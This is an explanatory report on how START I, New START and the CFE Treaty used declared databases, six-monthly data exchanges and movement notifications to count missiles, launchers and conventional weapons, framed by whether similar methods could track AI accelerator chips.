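# Data exchanges and movement notifications under START, New START and the CFE Treaty, and whether they could work for AI accelerators

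## What were these treaties counting, and why did they need regular data and notifications?

START I, New START and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) are arms control treaties from the end of the Cold War and the two decades after it. START I (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) and New START capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and of the Soviet Union, later Russia. CFE capped the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles and aircraft that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could keep in Europe. All three required rival states to give each other a complete list of the capped weapons at fixed intervals, and to report changes and movements in between, often within days. Like these weapons, AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, are hard to count accurately because they can be moved and their owners may want to hide them.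 They number in the millions and mostly belong to companies.

### Limits and dates

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991, and it was in force for fifteen years from December 1994. It gave each side seven years to reduce its forces to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads in total (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*). The missiles were intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), launched from silos or vehicles on land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The treaty also set sublimits, such as 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs. The United States wanted these because it regarded certain Soviet weapons as destabilizing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The Soviet Union dissolved before the treaty took effect, and Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and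 Ukraine carried out its obligations.

New START dropped the sublimits. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), in the "World and Japan" Database, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It entered into force in February 2011. NTI's *New START Treaty* records a single extension, after which the treaty expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

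The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts New START's warhead limit 74 percent below START I's, but the treaties count warheads differently, so the real cut can't be calculated from the two limits. Under START I, each side counted the other's silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers, assumed that every launcher held a missile, and multiplied by a number of warheads fixed for that missile type, in most cases the largest number tested on it. Bombers counted as fewer warheads than they could carry. A Soviet bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles generally counted as 8 warheads, though it could carry 16. New START counts the warheads actually on each deployed missile and treats every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead, whatever it can carry.

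CFE covered conventional weapons and many more states. Sixteen members of NATO and six of the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022), the aim was to make it harder for either bloc to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive. The treaty text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), sets the same ceilings for each bloc between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. It also limits any single country to roughly a third of the combined total, so no country may hold more than 13,300 tanks. The Warsaw Pact had fallen apart by the time the treaty took effect. By 1999, when the parties signed the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), the break-up of the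 Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia had raised their number to thirty.

| Treaty | Parties | In force | Central limits | Full data exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | United States; Soviet Union, then Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | 5 December 1994 to 5 December 2009 | Each side: 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers; 6,000 attributed warheads | Every six months |
| New START | United States; Russia | 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 | Each side: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers; 1,550 warheads; 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers | Every six months |
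| CFE | 22 states at signature, 30 by 1999 | From 9 November 1992, with no fixed term | Each bloc: 20,000 tanks; 30,000 armoured combat vehicles; 20,000 artillery pieces; 6,800 combat aircraft; 2,000 attack helicopters | Every year, on 15 December |

### What counted, and where it could be

A treaty-limited item is a weapon, launcher or vehicle that a treaty counts and caps. The drafters had to define these items precisely, because any vagueness would have become a loophole. The CFE Treaty defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through a full circle. Wheeled vehicles that entered service later and met the other criteria also counted. Tanks in historical collections or still on the production line did not count. Under the nuclear treaties, a missile starts to count when it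 first leaves the factory, and for missiles that their owner moves in pieces, the first stage counts as the whole missile.

Deployed items are those ready for use, such as a missile in its launcher; non-deployed ones are in storage, repair, transit or testing. Under New START, for example, the Pentagon planned for 14 submarines with 20 launch tubes each, or 280 launchers. Two of the submarines would always be in overhaul, so only 240 launchers would count as deployed. START I had been stricter about empty launchers. The United States removed its Peacekeeper missiles from 50 silos by 2005 but left the silos standing, and each one still counted under START I as if it held a missile.

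Negotiators worried that a state could quickly load spare, or non-deployed, missiles onto launchers and exceed the limit, which specialists call breakout. START I therefore limited each side to 250 non-deployed ICBMs for mobile launchers. New START does not cap non-deployed missiles. Instead, it limits each side to 800 launchers and bombers, and allows non-deployed missiles only at certain kinds of site or in transit between them for up to 30 days.

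Those sites are declared facilities, meaning bases, factories, depots and test ranges that a state has listed in the database. One is the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk, where American monitors watched what left the plant under START I. According to the Congressional Research Service, a state is in violation if one of its non-deployed missiles turns up at an unlisted facility, or at a different place from the one the database gives for that missile. Nobody has to prove that the state intended to cheat or that its total exceeds the cap.

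National technical means are the satellites, radars and listening equipment that a state uses to watch another from outside its territory. All three treaties forbid interference with them and concealment that would defeat them. START I also required the watched side to help. Up to seven times a year, a party could ask to see, for example, the bombers at a particular air base. The other side then had to start moving every movable bomber into the open within 12 hours, and leave them there until 18 hours after the request, so that satellites could photograph them.

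### Declare, update, check

Under all three treaties, each state starts by declaring everything the treaty covers, sends a notification whenever that declaration is no longer accurate, and lets the other parties check both with satellites and inspectors.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the START I declaration was a database that the two sides had to exchange before they signed. It covered the number, types, locations and technical characteristics of the weapons. CFE states handed over their figures on the day of signature, again 30 days after the treaty took effect, and then every December. Under CFE, each state had to destroy at least the difference between the holdings it first declared and the ceiling it had accepted. A state that left a thousand tanks off its list would have had a thousand fewer to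 scrap, which is a good reason not to take such a list on trust. Under the treaty, receiving another state's data does not imply "validation or acceptance" of it.

A declaration also goes out of date. CFE figures were valid as of 1 January, so by the following December they described forces nearly a year old. The nuclear data was updated every six months, but a missile could still lawfully make about six journeys between exchanges, even if each took the full 30 days allowed. New missiles were also being added, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union built dozens a year. To keep the data current, a missile's owner sends a notification when it leaves a factory or moves between declared facilities, and both sides amend their copy of the database. Notifications alone are weak evidence. They record only changes, so a current total cannot be calculated from them without an opening total, and a government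 that wants to hide a missile can fail to report it.

Satellites do not depend on the other side's honesty, but a photograph cannot always show whether a weapon has already been counted. A mobile launcher photographed beside a storage depot might be new, might have driven in from another base where analysts had already counted it, or might have been inside a shed at the depot for years. This mattered in the 1980s because the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had produced and feared that some might stay hidden and uncounted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

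Comparing the photograph with the database and the notifications gives the analyst a much narrower question. If the database doesn't list a launcher at that depot and no notification reports that one has arrived, the owner has to explain why it is there. Inspectors can then check details that a photograph doesn't show. Under New START, they may read the serial number on a missile and compare it with the number listed for that site. But each side is limited to 18 inspections a year, and a team without a list could count what it saw but could not tell whether any of it should be there. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes intelligence, which aims to learn everything about an adversary's forces, from verification, which requires more limited and specific information.

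The method also makes cheating harder. A government with extra missiles would have to build secret sites to keep them away from every declared facility, and without normal maintenance and practice it would be less sure that the missiles worked. The method still can't give certainty. American officials in the 1970s asked that a treaty be "adequately verifiable", meaning that they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification, which was supposed to catch lesser violations too. In practice the two standards were much alike. Paul Nitze, testifying in 1988 for a treaty on shorter-range missiles, promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

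The opening declaration is probably the weakest point, because weapons hidden before it don't appear in later notifications. This problem shrinks over time. By 2010 the United States had counted Russian missiles entering and leaving the force for fifteen years, and any that the Soviet Union had hidden before START I would have been old and probably badly maintained. That long record is one reason New START could use simpler checks than START I.

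### Treaties that did without

Earlier agreements relied almost entirely on satellites for verification. In the 1972 accords from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or hide forces from them, but did not specify what would count as hiding. SALT II, signed in 1979, added a simple database with the number of weapons in each category. It also required similar weapons under different limits, such as bombers with and without nuclear cruise missiles, to look different from the outside. It banned the encryption of missile test-flight data when this would impede verification, but let the country doing the testing decide which data the ban covered.

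This worked for silos, which are large and don't move. It worked poorly for mobile missiles, and the Soviet Union began deploying ICBMs on trucks and trains in the mid-1980s. The United States at first proposed banning them under START, partly because some doubted that it could count them. The Soviet Union refused. By then the two sides had a model in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the one Nitze defended), under which they exchanged detailed data, gave notice before moving or destroying missiles, and let inspectors onto each other's soil. START I applied that approach to weapons that both sides meant to keep.

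The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but contained no verification provisions. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty, since it only recorded reductions that both had already announced. The Bush administration also argued that START I's monitoring would continue. That monitoring could not have verified the new limit, because the Moscow Treaty never defined a deployed warhead. The United States counted bomber weapons stored near the bombers at their bases, while Russia counted no bomber weapons. START I's database assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile, which matched neither country's method.

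START I then expired in December 2009. For the next fourteen months the Moscow Treaty was the only limit on the two countries' strategic warheads, and it gave neither government a way to confirm the other's figure. Its ceiling applied only on 31 December 2012, and New START replaced the treaty in February 2011, before either side could have broken the limit.

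## What was in the START I database, and how was it kept current?

START I's database was part of the treaty but was in a separate document, the Memorandum of Understanding (MOU), which has four sections of totals followed by ten annexes of detail, A to J. The first edition described both sides' forces as of 1 September 1990. According to the American government's commentary on the MOU, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) republished, the two sides chose that date in late 1990 so that each would have time to study the other's figures before signing. The figures covered much of the infrastructure behind the nuclear forces, including sites that inspectors had no right to visit.

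### From the totals down to one base

Section I of the MOU gives the number of warheads that each type of missile or bomber counts as carrying, and each missile type's throw-weight, which is roughly the weight the missile can lift towards its target. Both sides had agreed to the missile figures. Most of the other data was each side's statement about its own forces, so the other side could later question a number without being told it had already accepted it.

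Section II has the totals for the treaty's central limits. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, another part of the American commentary, gives the figures for September 1990. The United States had 2,246 deployed missiles and bombers, which counted as 10,563 warheads, and the Soviet Union had 2,500, which counted as 10,271. Section III covers missiles that count as carrying fewer warheads than their type originally did. Section IV has totals for lesser limits, such as the one on fixed launchers for test flights. The Soviet Union declared 37 of these launchers, but the treaty allowed only 25, so it had to destroy 12 before the treaty took effect.

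The annexes hold the entries behind these totals. States did not have to resend all of them at every six-monthly data exchange.

| Annex | Contents | At each data exchange |
|---|---|---|
| A | ICBMs and their launchers, by base | Full data |
| B | SLBMs and their launchers, by submarine base | Full data |
| C | Heavy bombers, by air base | Full data |
| D | Missiles at space launch sites | Full data or "no change" |
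| E | Former declared facilities that their owner has closed under the treaty's rules | Full data or "no change" |
| F | Dimensions and other technical data for missiles, mobile launchers and support equipment | Full data or "no change" |
| G | Technical data and recognition features for bombers | Full data or "no change" |
| H | Technical data for the long-range nuclear cruise missiles that bombers carry | Full data or "no change" |
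| I | Other lists, such as weapons on static display, sites that make or test certain rocket motors, and inspectors' arrival points and flight routes | Full data or "no change" |
| J | No data, only rules for coordinates, site diagrams, photographs and measurements | Nothing to send |

The Section II totals are sums of entries in Annexes A, B and C, so a government that received the MOU could check them by adding up the figures for each base. But weapons weren't always listed at their actual locations. A submarine in overhaul was listed under its home base, because the negotiators wanted to keep naval shipyards, and the sensitive technology in them, outside the treaty. American submarines operating from Holy Loch in Scotland were listed under Charleston, South Carolina.

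For a base with road-mobile missiles, Annex A gives separate figures for each location within the base, covering launchers, missiles, the fixed structures that house the launchers, and support equipment. *Last START data exchange* (2009), a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces, includes a reader's summary of the entry for the base at Teykovo on 1 July 2009. The first of its four sites had three launchers with SS-25 missiles, the second had no launchers, and the third and fourth had nine and six launchers with the newer SS-27. Nine SS-25 launchers had recently left the second site, and the reader guessed that Russia was making room for a newer missile, the RS-24.

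The same reader accounted for all 67 of Russia's SS-27s: 49 in silos at Tatishchevo, 15 on the launchers at Teykovo, 2 in storage at Khrizolitovyy, and 1 at the Votkinsk plant.

*Annex J to the MOU* (U.S. State Department) set out how precise the data had to be. States gave positions to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, and a minute of latitude is about 1.9 kilometres. If two sites of the same type or appearance lay within a minute of each other, the owner had to give seconds as well. If the other side still thought that two sites looked the same, it could ask for help in telling them apart, and the owner had 15 days to answer. Site diagrams had to be to scale and show every building that was meant for declared weapons and large enough to hold them. Each weapon photograph had to include a measuring rod with black and white half-metre sections, so that an analyst could work out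 the weapon's size.

### What each side had to report, and when

The deadlines come from Section I of the treaty's notification rules, in U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*.

| Event | When the owner had to report it |
|---|---|
| The treaty enters into force | Full data within 30 days |
| A six-month period ends | Full data within 30 days |
| An entry in the database changes, including through an accident | Within 5 days |
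| Digging starts on a new ICBM silo | Within 5 days |
| Missiles pass to or from a third country under an existing arrangement | Within 48 hours |
| Weapons are about to appear at, or leave, a new facility | At least 30 days before |
| A new missile plant is about to send out its first missile | At least 90 days before |
| Missiles at a base are about to count as carrying fewer warheads | At least 30 days before |
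| Planned changes in deployed forces by the end of the year | By 1 February |

The six-month periods ran from the start of the month after the treaty took effect, so each data exchange described forces as of 1 January or 1 July. A later amendment to the protocol added the option of reporting "no change" for Annexes D to I.

Between exchanges, a change notification had to give the number and type of items, where they were, and the date of the change. For mobile missiles, it also gave the unique identifier. Each side sent these messages through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC), one in Washington and the other in Moscow. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* explains that the owner had to send only one message about an event, even if it affected many entries and fell under several rules. That message had to contain enough information for the other side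 to correct every affected entry.

START I needed a rule for accidents because a missile that had burned or sunk would otherwise have stayed in the database, even though inspectors could not have found it. When a weapon was lost, the owner had to report the assumed date, the approximate place, and the circumstances if it knew them. If a weapon was damaged beyond repair, the owner had to explain how the damage happened.

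Other notifications had to arrive before the event. Each side had to give 30 days' notice of a new facility, so a missile could not lawfully appear at a site the other side did not know about. A new missile plant required 90 days' notice, because the other side might have the right to station monitors at the gate and needed time to prepare. If the plant would make missiles for mobile launchers, or any missile at least as large as the smallest of those, a site diagram had to follow through diplomatic channels within 48 hours.

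States did not have to give advance notice of a new silo, since digging one takes months and satellites can see it. They had to report the site, the intended missile type and the starting date within five days of breaking ground. The silo counted toward the totals once the digging and concrete pouring were finished, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first, so a state could not keep it out of the totals by leaving it unfinished.

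By 1 February each year, each side sent the other a forecast of how many deployed missiles, launchers and bombers of each type it expected to have at the end of the year, and how many it planned to convert or eliminate. Bush and Gorbachev had agreed on this exchange at their June 1990 summit. The forecasts weren't binding, but if a state later expected to finish the year with more weapons of some type than it had forecast, it had to send the higher figure at least 30 days before exceeding the old one. The American commentary describes this as a confidence-building measure. During the seven years of reductions, the forecasts let each side judge whether the other was on course for the limits, and afterwards they made an unannounced build-up easier to notice.

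The MOU's totals left out some weapons. Once a state had eliminated nearly all the launchers for a type of missile, it could declare the type retired, and the remaining missiles were dropped from the main counts. The state then had to report their number and location in separate notifications, every three months for mobile missiles and every six months for others. Long-range cruise missiles without nuclear warheads also appeared only in notifications.

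### The arithmetic

Keeping the database current between exchanges was a matter of simple bookkeeping. For each facility and each type of weapon:

$$\text{new total} = \text{old total} + \text{arrivals} - \text{departures}$$

Departures include weapons that the owner destroys, fires in a test or loses in an accident. The formula applies separately to deployed and non-deployed items, so loading a spare missile into a launcher counts as a departure from one list and an arrival on the other.

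Suppose a crew lifts a faulty missile out of its silo and moves it to the base's maintenance building. The database doesn't change. Under Article III of the treaty (U.S. Department of State text), a missile that leaves its silo but stays at the base still counts as being in the silo until another missile takes its place.

The missile leaves for the plant on 10 March and arrives on 12 March. It is now non-deployed. Its owner must report the change in the data within five days, and must also send a movement notification within 48 hours of the end of the journey. The movement notification, due by 14 March, can satisfy both rules. It gives the missile's type, the two facilities and the dates, and the other side uses it to raise the plant's non-deployed total from 3 to 4. Under Article III the empty silo still counts as full, as the Peacekeeper silos did.

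On 20 March the crew loads one of the spares into the silo, so the base's non-deployed total falls from 2 to 1. The owner has until 25 March to report the loading.

| Entry | 1 March | 12 March | 20 March | Data exchange, 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed, at the base | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Non-deployed, at the base | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-deployed, at the plant | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total on the books | 55 | 56 | 55 | 55 |

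There were 55 real missiles throughout. The extra one on 12 March comes from counting the empty silo as full and also counting its missile at the plant. American negotiators had a reason to accept this double counting, since it stopped either side from excluding a silo by claiming it was empty.

If nothing else happens by 1 July, the next data exchange must show 50, 1 and 4. If someone had forgotten to send the March message about the spare, the other side's copy would still show two spares at the base, but the exchange would show one. Officials could ask for an explanation. If the January figures had matched, they would know that the mistake was less than six months old and would have only one base and one missile type to check. Without a full exchange, the error would carry over into every later total, and further errors would add to it.

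The full update exposed mistakes much better than lies, since a government could leave a missile out of both the update and the notifications. It could also miss errors that canceled out. If one missile left a base and another of the same type arrived, and neither move was reported, the totals still agreed. Notifications for silo missiles did not include the unique identifiers that would have exposed the swap.

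START I allowed a state to suspend its notifications in a crisis while it dispersed its forces from their bases to protect them. When it resumed notifications, it had to send a complete update, because the other side could no longer trust its own running totals.

The parties sometimes corrected the database. An agreement republished by FAS raised the opening figure for Soviet non-deployed mobile missiles from 60 to 66. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) records a smaller case, in which Russian inspectors found a mock-up of a Poseidon missile that the United States had mistakenly left off its list. The United States was to add it at the next data exchange.

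Some changes in the real data are harder to explain. Russia declared 50 deployed silo-based Topol-M missiles (a version of the SS-27) in January 2009 and 49 in July. *Last START data exchange* suggests that one missile was probably out of its silo on the reporting date. The missile at Votkinsk, back from Tatishchevo, seems to support this. But if Article III's rule applied, the total should have stayed at 50, so something else may have happened with that silo.

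### What the public could see

The treaty allowed each side to publish the September 1990 data and the accompanying photographs, but not coordinates or site diagrams. The text, in CNS's *Bilateral Measures* (2010), a briefing book from a nonproliferation research centre, left the rest to later consultations. In May 1994, seven months before the treaty took effect, the parties settled the question in an annex to the notification rules. U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) has that annex with later changes. It sorts 153 kinds of message into three groups:

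- A side could publish the information in 100 of them three months after the events they described. These included the six-monthly data, most change notifications, and journeys by non-deployed missiles.
- The same three-month delay applied to another 29, but the sender could forbid publication for as long as it liked. Examples are relocations of mobile launchers, exercises, and transfers of weapons to a third country, which in practice meant those between the United States and Britain.
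- The remaining 24 were confidential. They covered accidental losses, the unique identifiers of mobile missiles, requests to display weapons for satellites, and much of the business of the commission that handled disputes.

Neither side could ever publish the other's original messages, the coordinates in them, or people's names and passport numbers. The U.S. Department of Defense website still omits corrections to the coordinates and marks the agreement on them as confidential.

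Because of the three-month delay, the State Department did not publish the data for 1 January 2005 until 18 April, in a fact sheet that appears in the Acronym Institute's *US* (2005). These fact sheets gave totals for each country and each type of missile or bomber, but nothing about individual bases. Anyone who wanted those details could request the complete unclassified MOU from the department, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009).

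Officials told Hans Kristensen, who follows nuclear forces for FAS, that the government did not publish the whole document because Russia objected. The practice seems to have varied, since CNS's copy of the treaty links to July 1998 MOU data on the State Department's website. In *New START Data Exchange*, Kristensen worried that the public would see much less under New START, and it did.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1998) compared the September 1990 and January 1998 START data to show how far the reductions had gone. Between September 1990 and January 2009, the warhead count in the START data fell 47 percent for the United States, to 5,576, and 62 percent for the Soviet Union and then Russia, to 3,909.

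The official totals were higher than the number of usable weapons, and the base-level data helped analysts estimate that number. Officially, Russia had 814 deployed missiles and bombers in January 2009. *Last START data exchange* puts the number that could carry warheads at about 634, and at 608 by July. Most of the gap probably comes from launchers that Russia no longer used but that still counted because it had not yet destroyed them by the treaty's procedures.

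Readers also noticed a change in the American figures. The 50 empty Peacekeeper silos had counted as 500 warheads in 2005. In January 2009 the United States declared no Peacekeeper silos. It declared 50 more silos for Minuteman III, a smaller missile, but only 50 more Minuteman warheads than in 2005. By July the Peacekeeper silos were back on the list. When a commenter asked why, the reply was that the United States had declared them as Minuteman silos in January, apparently because they were empty and it could do so, but that its reason was hard to know.

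## How were mobile missiles tracked?

Mobile missiles were the hardest weapons to count under START I because their launchers, unlike silos, can move and be hidden in forests. A launcher may also be able to reload from a support vehicle and fire again, so even a perfect count of launchers doesn't show how many missiles a state could use.

States build mobile missiles so that an enemy can't find and destroy them in a surprise attack. A treaty that gave away their positions would have defeated that purpose. START I was meant to let each side count the other's mobile missiles in peacetime while revealing as little as possible about where any launcher was at a given moment. When Bush and Gorbachev signed it, its mobile rules covered three types of missile: the Soviet SS-24, which could ride on trains, the Soviet SS-25, which rode on trucks, and the American Peacekeeper. The Peacekeeper counted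 as a mobile type even though the United States deployed it only in silos.

### Home areas for trucks and trains

Each side could base its road-mobile launchers only in restricted areas. According to the treaty text from the U.S. Department of State, a restricted area could cover up to 5 square kilometres and hold up to ten launchers, all for the same type of missile. A deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, slightly smaller than England, surrounded it.

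Each side could use satellites to count launchers in the restricted area. The sheds there could not have room for more launchers than the database listed, so a site that declared six launchers could not have sheds for nine.

Launchers could drive around their deployment area for training or maintenance without notification, and the treaty did not limit how many could be out at once. Crews could also hide launchers there and at bases, because the ban on concealment from satellites did not cover normal concealment practices in either place. But deployment areas could not overlap, and each could contain only one base for road-mobile missiles, so if a satellite photographed a launcher on a forest road, analysts knew which base it should belong to.

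Trains needed different rules because they could travel anywhere on the rail network. Each side could have up to seven rail garrisons, each with no more than five parking sites. A garrison could have only two entrances, and none of its track could be more than 20 kilometres from an entrance. Each shed could hold one train.

No more than half of a side's rail launchers could be away from their garrisons on routine movements at once. The owner had to report each departure at least 24 hours in advance and each return within 24 hours. According to the commentary on the notification rules republished by FAS, the return notifications were for checking this limit. A side with 36 rail launchers could have 18 out, and the other side could track the number out by adding departures and subtracting returns.

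A missile train can also look much like any other train, so all trains carrying the same type of missile had to have the same arrangement of launchers and support cars. If a train's arrangement changed during a routine movement or a relocation, the owner had to report afterwards when and on which part of the route it changed, so that analysts could interpret their photographs.

START I's displays for satellites, which the first section described for bombers, also covered mobile launchers. A side could name restricted areas at one of the other side's bases, as long as no more than 10 percent of the other side's deployed road-mobile launchers were based in those areas. The other side then had to open the roofs of the sheds and park the launchers beside them or halfway out. For trains, a request could cover up to eight parking sites, with at most two in any one garrison, and each train had to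 leave its shed completely. Neither side could pick the same base or parking site more than twice a year.

A display covered only the launchers inside the restricted area, so it could expose an extra launcher in a shed there but was much less useful for detecting one in the forest.

### Serial numbers and factory gates

These rules tracked launchers but did not establish how many missiles there were. To help count the missiles, START I required each one built for mobile launchers to carry a unique identifier, which was its production serial number or a copy of it. The owner applied the number using its own technology.

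Each side had to send the other a list of these numbers within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force. The list gave each missile's location or, if it was travelling, its destination. Later messages included a missile's number when it arrived somewhere new, changed status or was about to be destroyed.

The six-monthly data exchange did not include missiles' serial numbers, because the MOU did not list them as a category of data. The receiving side had to keep its own list from the notifications. With that list, it could detect an unreported swap of two mobile missiles between bases, because inspectors would find serial numbers at the wrong bases.

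Serial numbers don't help track a missile that its owner never declares. START I therefore let each side permanently station monitors at the other's plants that made missiles for mobile launchers, to confirm how many were produced. The treaty listed two Soviet plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Pavlograd in Ukraine, and an American plant in Utah that assembled the Peacekeeper.

Monitoring a plant's gate works only if missiles can't be assembled elsewhere. The treaty therefore controlled the largest part of the missile, the solid-fuel motor of its first stage. Once a motor had a nozzle, it could leave the plant only as part of an assembled first stage or a complete missile, which monitors would count. Motors without nozzles were allowed only at listed sites. Inspectors could also visit certain other plants to check for secret missile assembly.

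A year after a side reported that a plant had stopped making mobile missiles, the right to keep monitors there would end, but not before 31 May 1995.

### Journeys and deadlines

Reporting requirements depended on what was moving and why. The deadlines below come from the U.S. State Department's text of the notification rules. Those for operational dispersals are in Section X, and the rest are in Section II.

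| Journey | Limits | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Transit: a non-deployed missile or launcher travels between facilities | 30 days | Within 48 hours after arrival |
| Routine movement by road | Must stay in the deployment area | None |
| Routine movement by rail | At most half of rail launchers out at once | At least 24 hours before departure; within 24 hours after return |
| Relocation: a launcher with its missile moves to a different facility | 25 days; at most 15 percent of road launchers or 20 percent of rail launchers at once, or five if that is more | At least 24 hours before departure; within 48 hours after arrival |
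| Exercise dispersal: launchers leave their bases for an exercise | 30 days; at most two in any two calendar years | Within 18 hours after the start; within 8 hours after the end |
| Operational dispersal: forces leave their bases in earnest | None | Within 18 hours after the start, with reasons; another message at the end |

Relocations had the strictest rules because they took launchers out of their deployment areas. The owner's first notice gave the starting point, destination, departure date and number of launchers. The owner had to report any change of plan at least 12 hours before the scheduled date, and send a new notice for a delay of more than four days.

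The message after arrival added the missile's serial number. If the launcher had travelled by road outside the deployment area, the message also listed its positions there, with dates and times, including at least one for every four days. The other side received these positions only after the journey, when they were no longer useful for attacking the launcher, but its analysts could still compare them with earlier satellite photographs. If a photograph showed a launcher on a road 500 kilometres from the nearest missile base and no message explained it, the launcher was probably undeclared.

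Exercise dispersals let a side practise sending many launchers out together. The first message could arrive up to 18 hours after the exercise began. During the exercise, the other side could not ask for displays at the bases involved or choose them for inspection. To prevent a side from using exercises to avoid inspectors, the treaty also barred it from starting one at a base that the other side had already chosen for inspection.

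At the end of a dispersal, the owner had to report how many launchers had not returned to each restricted area or garrison. It also had to give each missing launcher's location and the reason it was there, unless it was a road launcher and the owner was willing to take inspectors to it. Inspectors could then visit some of the bases and count the launchers.

An operational dispersal was for a real crisis, when a government feared an attack on its forces. The treaty let it send out as many mobile launchers, submarines and bombers as it wanted, for as long as it wanted. It could also suspend its notifications, refuse inspections and displays, and stop destroying weapons. It still had to give advance notice of missile test launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

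This exception was necessary because messages about relocations and returning trains would have helped an attacker find the launchers or work out how many were still at their bases. Few governments would have kept sending them in such a crisis, whatever the treaty required. The drafters allowed parties to stop sending the messages but required them to explain why.

The drawback is that a government could stop sending notifications just when its rival most wanted them, and no rule set a deadline for resuming. Once the dispersal was over, the government had three days to send either a full new set of data, with notices of journeys still under way, or every message it had held back. Inspections resumed after four days. For the next thirty days, the other side could ask for two displays on top of its usual seven a year.

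### One missile from factory to scrap

For example, a hypothetical SS-25 missile leaves Votkinsk by train on 1 March 1996, passes the American monitors at the gate, and begins to count under the treaty. On 4 March it reaches a loading facility, where crews put missiles onto launchers. Russia has until 6 March to report the transit.

On 21 March the missile leaves on its launcher and becomes deployed. They reach their restricted area on 24 March. From 1 to 9 June 1998 they move to another base. In 2008 the missile comes off its launcher and travels alone to an elimination facility, where workers destroy it.

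| Event | Latest date for the message | Serial number included? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives at the loading facility, 4 March 1996 | 6 March | Yes |
| Leaves for its base, 21 March 1996 | 20 March | No |
| Arrives at its base, 24 March 1996 | 26 March | Yes |
| Leaves for another base, 1 June 1998 | 31 May | No |
| Arrives at the other base, 9 June 1998 | 11 June | Yes |
| Arrives at the elimination facility, 8 May 2008 | 10 May | Yes |
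| Planned start of elimination, 20 June 2008 | 21 May | Yes |
| Elimination starts, 20 June 2008 | 25 June, unless inspectors attend | Yes |
| Elimination ends, 22 June 2008 | 27 June | Yes |

This comes to nine messages in twelve years, or eight if inspectors are there when the elimination starts. The June 1998 arrival message would include positions on the road, such as those on 3 and 7 June. If the elimination had taken place in the treaty's first seven years, Russia would also have had to list its start date in a yearly schedule.

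Russia would not have to report much of what happened to the missile. Its launcher could leave the restricted area for training every week without Russia reporting it. If the base took part in an exercise dispersal, the messages would name the base and mention this launcher only if it failed to return. In each data exchange, the missile would be one unit in its base's total. Taking it off its launcher in 2008 would not require a message either, because a missile that stayed at its base still counted as being on its launcher, just as a silo-based missile would have counted as being in its silo.

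The other side could still check the messages against each other and against what it saw. The monitors at Votkinsk would have counted a missile leaving on 1 March, so if no transit message followed, American officials would know the message was missing. The serial number in the 1998 message should match the one from 1996. The 2008 messages should give the same number, or Russia would be claiming to have destroyed a missile it had never declared.

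### What New START changed

New START dropped most of these rules. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the American government's commentary on the treaty, explains that a deployed mobile launcher still needed a home base but could go anywhere. The treaty set no deployment areas or limits on relocations, and required no messages when launchers left on patrol or returned. The commentary says the treaty let mobile missiles operate "unhampered" because those in the field are likely to survive an attack and are therefore stabilizing. Another reason may be that by 2009 only Russia still had mobile ICBMs, so the old movement restrictions affected Russia alone.

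The permanent monitoring at Votkinsk ended as well. In its place, each side had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left a plant. This covered all the mobile missiles then in service, as well as solid-fuelled silo and submarine missiles. The notice gave the missiles' type, number and serial numbers, and the plant's name and coordinates.

The notice was meant to give the other side time to watch by satellite as the missile left. This was a weaker check than having resident monitors at the gate, because a satellite has to be overhead at the right time and clouds can block its view. The notice system also depended more on the owner's honesty, because monitors could count a missile without being told about it.

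START I required serial numbers only on missiles for mobile launchers, but New START required them on every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber. Each side chose its own method of marking, and the United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers. Neither side could change a number after reporting it.

Many of these numbers would have been hidden inside a sealed launch canister or a silo, so the owner had to repeat each number on the canister, or on or near the launcher, where inspectors could read it. This let inspectors detect swaps between silos that might not show up in START I's messages.

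New START kept START I's 30-day limit on transit but changed the reporting deadline. An owner reported most transits under the general five-day rule for changes in the database, instead of within 48 hours of arrival.

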